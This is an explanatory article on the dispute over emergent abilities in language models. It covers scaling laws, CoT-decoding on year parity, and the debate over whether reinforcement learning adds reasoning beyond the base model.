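# Does reasoning in language models grow with scale? Flat tasks and the dispute over emergent abilities

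## What it means for an ability to emerge with scale

An emergent ability of a language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The phrase became common after 2022, when a group of researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. On dozens of other tasks, even the largest models of the time did no better than guessing. Both patterns look odd because models get smoothly better at predicting text, the task they are pretrained on, as they grow. Researchers disagree about how much these patterns come from the models and how much from the way people test them.

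### Prediction, size and loss

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The computation depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of some real text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody programs the model with the rules of addition or the birth dates of actors. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is called a base model.

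"Scale" covers a model's parameters, its training data and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used in training. Researchers report compute as well as parameters because a parameter count doesn't show how much training a model received. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

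Success in pretraining is measured by the loss, which is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over a large body of text. A token contributes 0.69 to the average if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if the probability was one tenth, and 0 if the model was certain of it. Some papers call the same quantity log-perplexity.

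Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and found that the loss follows a power law. With N parameters and enough data,

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Data and compute obey laws of the same shape. The version in use today adds up a fixed floor, a term that shrinks with parameters and a term that shrinks with data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes that formula as still the basis for pretraining, and adds that getting from the loss to performance on particular tasks has proved harder. It is not difficult to see why. The loss averages over an enormous variety of text, and very little of that text is, say, three-digit addition.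 A model could go from failing at addition to mastering it while the average barely moved.

### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Under either rule, the chosen token is added to the text and the model predicts the next one from there, so an early choice can constrain everything after it.

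Whether a model solves a problem can depend on elicitation, which is whatever a tester does to draw an ability out of a trained model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example. A shop sells glasses at $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer wants 16. Under greedy decoding, the base version of Google's PaLM 2 gives a direct answer of "$60.00", which is wrong. When Wang and Zhou started it on the tenth most probable first token instead, the same model, with identical parameters, wrote out a calculation, called a chain of thought: 16 glasses at full price come to $80, the discount takes off $16, and the customer pays $64. Testers more often get a chain of thought by asking for one or by putting worked examples in the prompt.

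Any score also needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. This is 50% on questions with two possible answers, 25% on four-way multiple choice, and practically zero when the model has to write out a number. On a small test, guessing can score well above or below the chance level. Someone who guesses at 32 two-way questions will usually get anywhere from 11 to 21 right.

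### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt and then asks a new question, without changing the model's parameters. In this setting, they count an ability as emergent if performance is close to random up to some scale and well above random beyond it. Some of their examples follow, each with the smallest model in its family that performed well above random.

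| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
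| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability emerges can differ between model families, and Wei and colleagues do not present it as fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data may be the reason, though nobody has isolated the cause.

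A task that looks flat may need a larger model than anyone has tried. When given one solved example, GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context at every size, and its developers suspected that the problem was its architecture, which reads only from left to right. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. A 2022 paper listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that were flat for every model it compared, including sudoku and keeping track of objects that people swap with one another. The sorting involved some judgement, since two of the paper's authors decided by eye what counted as near random. One of the tasks they classed as emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

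"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also claims that an emergent ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the results of small models, because they lack it. This is true of accuracy alone, since extrapolating from a row of scores at 50% predicts 50%. Other measurements of small models could still give some warning. An appendix to the paper reports LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss fell with scale even where accuracy stayed near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, and the two losses diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose. So the models were changing all along, but not obviously in a way that helped them choose the right answer, and the analysis found no way to predict where accuracy would begin to rise.

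### Four things called emergence

Much of the later dispute turns on which property people have in mind when they use the word.

The one-sentence definition requires only that an ability be present in larger models and absent from smaller ones, which is a weak condition. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in a footnote with professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five but gained them through steady improvement. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) adds that if the training text contains material like the test, a larger model should do better because it has more capacity to learn that material.

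Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence from Steinhardt's essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), which uses the word for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, whether sudden or gradual, and keeps "phase transition" for sharp changes. For example, a growing lump of uranium goes critical suddenly, while the division of labour develops gradually as a population grows. Later usage has mostly dropped this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes suddenness in its definition of emergence, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, treat sharpness and unpredictability as what needs explaining.

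Whether a rise looks sharp depends partly on how many model sizes researchers trained. Rogers and Luccioni think models of intermediate size would probably reveal a smooth curve. The gaps between sizes can be wide, as in the Gopher family, where the TruthfulQA result depends on a model with 280 billion parameters and the next one down has 7 billion. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei grants that the curve might look smooth under enough magnification, but argues that the flat stretch would still be flat and wouldn't help anyone predict the rise.

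That answer emphasizes unpredictability over sharpness. A change can be both sharp and predictable, as when water boils abruptly at a known temperature. Wei says OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while on other tasks even models with half the compute give no guidance. Rogers and Luccioni object that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI knew its target beforehand and worked to make the scaling predictable, while nobody had done the same for BIG-Bench. The objection seems fair, because predictability depends on the forecaster's data and methods as well as on the model. A better method can make an ability predictable without any change in the model.

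"Emergence" has an older meaning in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use it to mean that a system has organised itself so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict it. They give the example of fluid dynamics, which predicts a fluid's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Replacing many fine variables with a few coarse ones in this way is called coarse-graining, and it doesn't involve a jump.

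In a language model the fine variables are the parameters and the internal signals that they produce. Evidence of emergence would then be some compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to them. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- a new internal organisation that arises with scale and permits a simpler description
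- a rapid transition to a new organisation, as when a material changes phase
- compressed internal representations that the model actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of capabilities from one task to solve different ones

An accuracy curve establishes none of these. A program missing its final loop may fail every test and then pass once the loop is added, and Krakauer and colleagues do not count such a jump as emergence. They also distrust the analogy with boiling, because the experimenter there changes only the temperature, whereas "scale" refers to billions of parameters set individually by training and to a large amount of human writing.

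Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and most of the 137 abilities they count in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have never been tested against the standard. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies the term more readily. On his account, an ability such as recognising a cat belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron, and nobody can in practice derive it from what the neurons do. That may be true, but it applies to small networks as much as to large ones, so it cannot identify which abilities arrive with scale.

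An invented example shows how far these meanings diverge. Suppose that seven models, each twice the size of the last, take a long test of two-way questions:

| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 55% | 62% | 69% | 76% | 83% |

The ability is absent at 1 and 2 billion parameters and present at 64 billion, so it is emergent by the one-sentence definition. The improvement is not sharp, since no doubling in size adds more than seven points, but the published graph would show a jump from 50% to 83% if the developer had trained only the models with 2 and 64 billion parameters. A forecaster who had only the two smallest models would have expected scores to stay at 50%, while one who had the first five could have predicted the last two scores exactly by drawing a straight line. For Krakauer and colleagues, the table cannot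 show whether the ability is emergent unless somebody also looks inside the models.

### Three explanations for a jump or a flat line

When accuracy stays at chance over a range of model sizes, and perhaps then rises, the simplest explanation is that accuracy reflects what the models can actually do. Small models cannot do the task, and if a larger one can, it has learned something in training that they lack. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports evidence of this kind. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned particular patterns of attention, meaning which earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next. Transplanting the learned patterns into an earlier snapshot of the model could produce the ability there too.

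Performance can also stay flat with scale because the way a model is made to answer hides an ability it has. Wang and Zhou found that larger PaLM 2 models did no better than smaller ones at saying directly whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, but became almost perfect when the decoding let them state the year first. The flat result measured only how well the models answered directly.

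The remaining possibility is that the model improved steadily but the score didn't show it. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model can get better at each digit for a long time before its score rises. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most reported jumps come from scores of this type.

More than one of these can be true of the same curve. Wei and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting itself as an emergent ability, because it did not help LaMDA models with mathematical word problems until the models reached about 68 billion parameters. A prompt that uncovers an ability in a large model may do nothing for a small one, and in that case the jump depends on both the prompt and the model.

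## The year-parity puzzle under greedy decoding and CoT-decoding

To answer whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, a model needs only to recall the birth year and make a trivial judgement about it. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM 2 models of several sizes this question about 100 names from an existing list of top celebrities, and checked each birth year by web search. The prompt contained only the question, marked "Q:", and then "A:" for the model to continue, with no solved examples or request for reasoning. They included the two labels only because a base model without them tends to continue the question instead of answering it.

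They scored the models under greedy decoding and under CoT-decoding, their own method, which compares several possible answers and keeps one. They also tested Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Greedy decoding | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Small | 61% | 65% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 55% | 89% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 57% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 35% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 62.2% | 73.5% |

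On 100 such questions, guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, so the greedy PaLM 2 results are close to chance, and they don't rise with size. The same models improved with size on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths word problems. Greedy accuracy there rose from 9% for the smallest PaLM 2 to 35% for Large. Earlier studies had found that GPT-4 also scored close to 50% on year parity when it had to answer directly.

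The task is puzzling because each of its parts is easy. Wang and Zhou took it from Allen-Zhu and Li, who had found that leading models were almost perfect at recalling a celebrity's birth year and at telling whether a given year is even. The models failed only when they had to do both in a direct answer. Allen-Zhu and Li attributed this failure to a weakness in manipulating stored knowledge.

### How CoT-decoding works

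The method changes nothing in the model or the prompt. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the question and computes a probability for every possible first token of the answer. The program takes the ten most probable.
2. From each of these ten tokens, the model continues by greedy decoding. This gives ten complete answers, or paths, and the path from the most probable token is the ordinary greedy answer.
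3. The program finds the words in each path that state the final answer. For PaLM 2, Wang and Zhou appended "So the answer is" to the path, let the model finish the sentence, and looked for the same words in the original path. For Mistral they simply took the last number, or the last "even" or "odd".
4. The program computes how confident the model was in those words, and keeps the path with the highest confidence.

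Confidence is the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the answer:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at position t, given the preceding text. If the answer is the single token "odd", and the model gives "odd" a probability of 0.56 and "even" 0.44, Δ is 0.12. A value near 1 means that the most probable token had almost all the probability at each position in the answer.

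Wang and Zhou print six of the ten paths that PaLM 2 Large produced for Nicolas Cage, who was born in 1964:

| Rank of first token | Path | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 5 | He was born in an even year. | 0.0 |
| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

The greedy answer is wrong, and the model gave it only slightly more probability than the alternative. Both paths that state the year end in the right answer with a confidence (Δ) above 0.9. CoT-decoding would select the last of the six paths. A variant of the method adds up Δ over all the paths that reach the same answer, which makes the result less sensitive to small differences between paths. Over these six paths, the total is 2.13 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd".

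In another example from Wang and Zhou, the greedy path has reached "Nicolas Cage was born in", and the alternatives for the next token include both "an", which leads to "an odd year", and the start of "1964, which is an even year". Branching in the middle of the sentence would therefore also have worked on this question. But when a model begins its answer to a small addition problem with the wrong number, later branches seldom lead to the correct answer.

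A high Δ indicates that the parity matches the stated year, but not that the year is correct. After the model writes "1964", "even" is nearly certain, but it would be just as certain after "1966". Consistent with this, CoT-decoding's remaining errors on PaLM 2 usually came from a wrong birth year followed by the correct parity for that year.

### Why sampling and ranking by probability did not help

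The higher score did not come from generating ten answers instead of one. Wang and Zhou tested other ways of choosing among the ten paths from PaLM 2 Large, on year parity and on the first 100 GSM8K problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Year parity | GSM8K, first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 57% | 44% |
| Most probable of ten paths | 55% | 37% |
| Most probable of ten, adjusted for length | 57% | 51% |
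| Most confident answer of ten (CoT-decoding) | 95% | 72% |

The ten paths included good ones, but the model didn't give them the highest probabilities. A person might type many things after "A:", and a short reply is more common than written steps. Confidence in the answer was a good marker of written steps. On the 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the most confident paths contained a chain of thought.

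Ordinary sampling also favours short replies, because most of the probability for the first token falls on openings that lead to a direct answer. Ten samples may therefore contain ten direct answers. CoT-decoding avoids this by starting from ten different first tokens, whether or not they are likely. Sampling also draws every later token at random, which adds errors to the calculations it does start. Wang and Zhou drew ten samples for each of 50 GSM8K problems at temperature 0.7, and fewer than 30% of the responses contained a correct chain of thought. On the full GSM8K test, Mistral-7B scored 9.9% with greedy decoding and 7.5% with temperature sampling. It scored 12.9% when the most common answer among ten samples was used, and 25.1% with CoT-decoding.

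### Why Mistral scored below chance

Mistral's 35% is well below the 50% expected from chance, and a guesser would get 35 or fewer of 100 questions right only about twice in a thousand tries. Wang and Zhou don't comment on the figure, but the scoring they describe may explain it.

The program takes the last "even" or "odd" in Mistral's reply as its answer. When asked whether the actor Daniel Portman was born in an even or odd year, Mistral replied only "1992" under greedy decoding. This contains neither word, and the printed example gives no confidence for it. If the program marks such replies wrong, the score can fall well below half. If 30 of 100 replies were bare years and the other 70 were random guesses, the score would be about 35%. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has published a count of the bare years. A constant bias towards one word could also produce a score this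 low, but only if about two thirds of the people named were born in years of the opposite parity.

If the explanation is right, part of Mistral's failure comes from how its answers are scored. A model that replies "1992" has done the hard part by giving a year, but hasn't said whether it is even or odd. CoT-decoding would help in these cases because it looks for a path that contains an answer to score. One of the other Portman paths gives a date in 1992 and then concludes that the year was even, with a confidence of 0.968.

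Mistral's figures also aren't quite comparable with PaLM 2's. Mistral is small and often gets birth years wrong, so Wang and Zhou prompted it for each year separately and graded its parity answers against those years. A wrong birth year therefore doesn't lower Mistral's score if the model gives the same year both times.

### Tasks with more steps

Year parity needs two steps, and CoT-decoding helped much less when a coin-flip task needed three or four. In that task, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. Wang and Zhou found that CoT-decoding raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, from 53% to 57% with three, and from 48% to 55% with four. Each test has 100 questions, so a gain of four points could be luck.

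The model wrote out steps for the longer problems but lost track of the coin. In one path, it correctly lists two people who leave the coin alone and one who flips it, then concludes that the coin is still heads up. In the arithmetic problem 6 + 8 × 3 + 5, the selected path works from left to right and gets 47 instead of 35. Wang and Zhou report that correct paths turn up when a solution takes one or two steps and become scarce at three or more, and they connect this with how often similar material appears in pretraining text. On such tasks, the model has to learn a procedure from worked examples in the prompt, because changing the first token can't teach it one. They also grant that for a hard enough question, none of the ten first tokens may lead to a correct path.

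### Was the ability already there?

Wang and Zhou conclude that pretrained models can already reason on many tasks and that greedy decoding hides it. They have good grounds for this, because nobody showed PaLM 2 how to break the question into parts, its parameters didn't change, and the selection rule doesn't use the correct answers. That the rule still picks the right answer 95% of the time is good evidence for their conclusion. Merely finding the right answer somewhere among the ten paths would not be, since ten blind guesses on a two-way question include it 99.9% of the time.

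An obvious objection is that writing the year down changes the task. To answer directly, the model has to recall the year and judge its parity before it produces the word "even" or "odd". On the path that begins "1964", it first recalls the year, then judges the parity of a number already in the text. Models could already do each of these easy tasks. On this view, CoT-decoding lets the model avoid answering directly, and doesn't reveal a hidden ability to do so.

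The confidence scores support the objection. If PaLM 2 Large had worked out the parity internally and greedy decoding had only failed to output it, the direct answers should lean towards "even". In the Cage example, the four paths without a year have confidences between 0 and 0.207, and two of them end in "odd". One question is weak evidence, but the greedy score of 57% over all 100 names also supports the objection. So the flat line seems accurate for direct answers.

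The results for PaLM 2 Small further complicate the idea of a hidden ability. Small gained only four points from CoT-decoding, and Wang and Zhou explain that, even with the correct year, models of this size often can't tell whether it is odd or even. CoT-decoding therefore had little hidden ability to reveal in Small. This suggests that the rise from 65% to 95% with CoT-decoding is a real effect of scale, which greedy decoding concealed because the larger models didn't use their better component skills.

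### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Further training can do permanently what CoT-decoding does at read-out, by making the path with written steps the most probable one. Wang and Zhou saw signs of this in instruction-tuned models, whose chains of thought were already mostly among the first few paths. In 2025 a much larger dispute began over the same question in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful solutions more probable. Models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers dispute whether they have learned to solve new problems or have become more reliable on problems that the base model could sometimes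 solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy.

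The measure can reverse a ranking based on average accuracy. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 5%, and after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 7.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

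Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In one training run they tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. In a check on only two problems, the base model assigned its trained version's solutions probabilities similar to those of its own more probable solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes the model find existing paths more often but leaves it bounded by the base model. Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

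With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems with an accuracy below 5%, and for 24 of these at least one solution was sound. On AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the same was true of five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck because the code must pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

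A reply two months later, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), applied the stricter standard throughout, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. This weakens the claim that base models cover more problems, at least in mathematics, but it does not explain the programming results.

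Pass@k also differs from what Wang and Zhou showed. CoT-decoding picks one path out of ten without knowing the answer, whereas a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts needs someone with an answer key to identify the correct attempt. A correct path exists in both cases, but it is much harder to say that the model has an ability when finding that path requires the answer key.

### Sharpening the base model without training

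If reinforcement learning only makes probable solutions more probable, a sampling method should be able to do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α, then rescales the results to add up to one. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

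Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it applies the power to one token at a time rather than to the whole response. Suppose that opening A leads to one possible response, with a probability of 0.4, and that opening B leads to three, with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² = 0.16 and B by 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely. Power sampling weights A by 0.4² = 0.16 and B by 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to a few probable responses over those that lead to many improbable ones.

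Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the target. The model writes a block of text. The program picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable each version is. After ten rounds, the program moves to the next block. This method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

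On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling, and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Low temperature alone therefore produced two thirds of the gain from training, and power sampling produced most of the rest. On HumanEval, a programming test, power sampling beat the trained models, by 57.3% to 53.7% for the same Qwen model and by 73.2% to 13.4% for Phi-3.5-mini. The gap for Phi is so large partly because training on mathematics had lowered its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. *Power-SMC* (2026), a later version of the procedure, reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times as quickly.

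Sharpening can only help where the more probable responses are also the better ones. That wasn't true on year parity, where the most probable of PaLM 2's ten paths was right just 55% of the time. It seems not to be true of hard mathematics either. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on AIME problems with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain over greedy decoding. More of the responses ended in repetition or gave no final answer. On MATH-500, power sampling helped by only two to four points. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling baseline already used a temperature of 0.6.

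### A few borrowed tokens

To find where training makes the difference, Zhang and colleagues then ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version they had trained with reinforcement learning, and compared the two models' most probable next tokens at every step. The base model generated the next token except at the roughly 4% of positions where these differed, where they used the trained model's token instead. They also tried several simpler changes, on 120 AIME problems.

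| What produced the answer | Accuracy | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright". Starting the base model's answer with that word is almost the same intervention as Wang and Zhou's, since only the first token changes, and it recovers about a third of the gain from training. The base model could evidently produce better solutions than the ones it tended to start.

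Most of the gain came from later choices, which were hard to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a step, but when Zhang and colleagues had the base model write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would diverge, but it didn't supply the right token.

How to describe this depends on what counts as reasoning. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in those successful solutions, including the calculations, which supports the view that training mostly steers abilities it already had. But recognizing when a total might contain a double count, and stopping to check, is a large part of solving a competition problem. If the base model can't identify when to check, it lacks something that the trained model has.

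The borrowed tokens also complicate the argument from pass@k. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's narrow range of solutions therefore understates the value of its individual choices.

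### When no attempt succeeds

The training method itself gives a reason to expect limits. In its most common form, the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for all attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

It makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

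This doesn't happen with easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before training but solved afterward. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, so reinforcement learning had plenty of successes to build on. The same study found that short training mostly improved answer format, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

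To get past the dead zone, Cai and colleagues sampled each training problem up to 256 times and chose ten that the model rarely solved and ten that it never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20, and the weaker model trained on them briefly before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that a model can move beyond its starting range with very little teaching. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, because the new solutions came from another model.

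All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning would eventually outperform its base model at large k. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

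## Birth-month parity in models trained on invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people, then asked them whether each person was born in an even month. The models could recall almost every birth date, but when they had to answer directly, they needed thousands of practice questions to do much better than guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the weakness is probably inherent to language models and that larger ones won't easily overcome it. Their experiment is good evidence that models learn this skill very slowly, but much weaker evidence about whether larger models would do better.

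### Why the people had to be invented

A model that correctly says Joe Biden, born in 1942, was not born in an odd year might have recalled the year and judged it to be even, or its training text might have contained a sentence saying much the same thing. If the model answers wrongly, it may never have learned the year or what "odd" means, or it may have learned both and failed to combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to study only that last failure, but nobody can search a model's internet training text well enough to rule out the other explanations.

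When the people are invented, the experimenters write all of the text about them. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, drawing each one's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies, using about 50 templates for each kind of sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A name gives no clue to the birth month, and no biography mentions whether the month is even.

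A companion paper, Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), distinguishes memorizing a text from extracting a fact from it. Models trained on a single biography of each person could reproduce the text but correctly answered only 9.7% of simple questions about the people in it. Models trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, correctly answered more than 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li used these varied biographies for the parity experiment so that failures would not come from poor recall.

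### Direct answers and written months

Allen-Zhu and Li's main model followed the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. After pretraining, it could be made to recall nearly every birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" and tested it on 50,000 other people. These people's biographies were in the pretraining data, but the fine-tuning data included no parity questions about them. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices, because retraining all the weights gave worse results.

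In a second version, half of the training answers stated the birth month before the "yes" or "no". Allen-Zhu and Li call the stated month a hint, but the model has to generate it at test time. A special token controls whether the model writes the hint or answers directly. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 test people, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples | Direct answer, no hints in training | Direct answer, hints in training | Month written first |
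|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 | 67.3% | 72.7% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| 25,000 | 86.4% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The model has only 12 months to sort into odd and even, and 10,000 examples cover each month more than 800 times. Yet after 10,000 examples it scored 75.9% when it answered directly, which is what it would get by knowing the answer for about half of the people and guessing for the rest. When it wrote the month first, it scored 94.2%, and most of its errors came from writing the wrong month. It wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it answered correctly in all of those cases and guessed in the others, it would score 95.5%, close to its actual score.

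Training with hints raised accuracy on direct answers by only two to five points. Allen-Zhu and Li treat this as no improvement, which is slightly too strong, because the gain appears at every training size. Extra training on recall helped even less. A model first fine-tuned to answer questions like "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" scored 76.4% on parity after 10,000 examples, compared with 75.9% without that fine-tuning.

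### Renaming a fact and sorting it

Majors were harder than months. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, which the model had to learn from the fine-tuning questions. These are the results after 50,000 examples:

| Question | Chance | Direct answer | Major written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the major's number? | 1% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the number is divided by 20? | 5% | 33.4% | 97.8% |
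| What is the remainder when it is divided by 5? | 20% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between their two numbers? | 1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first and third rows show that the models usually gave the number correctly but usually got the remainder wrong, even though the number determines the remainder. Communications, for example, is number 28, so its remainder is 3. The gap was smaller for months. After 10,000 examples, the models, answering directly, gave the month's number correctly 91.6% of the time but its parity only 75.9% of the time, although parity is the less informative answer.

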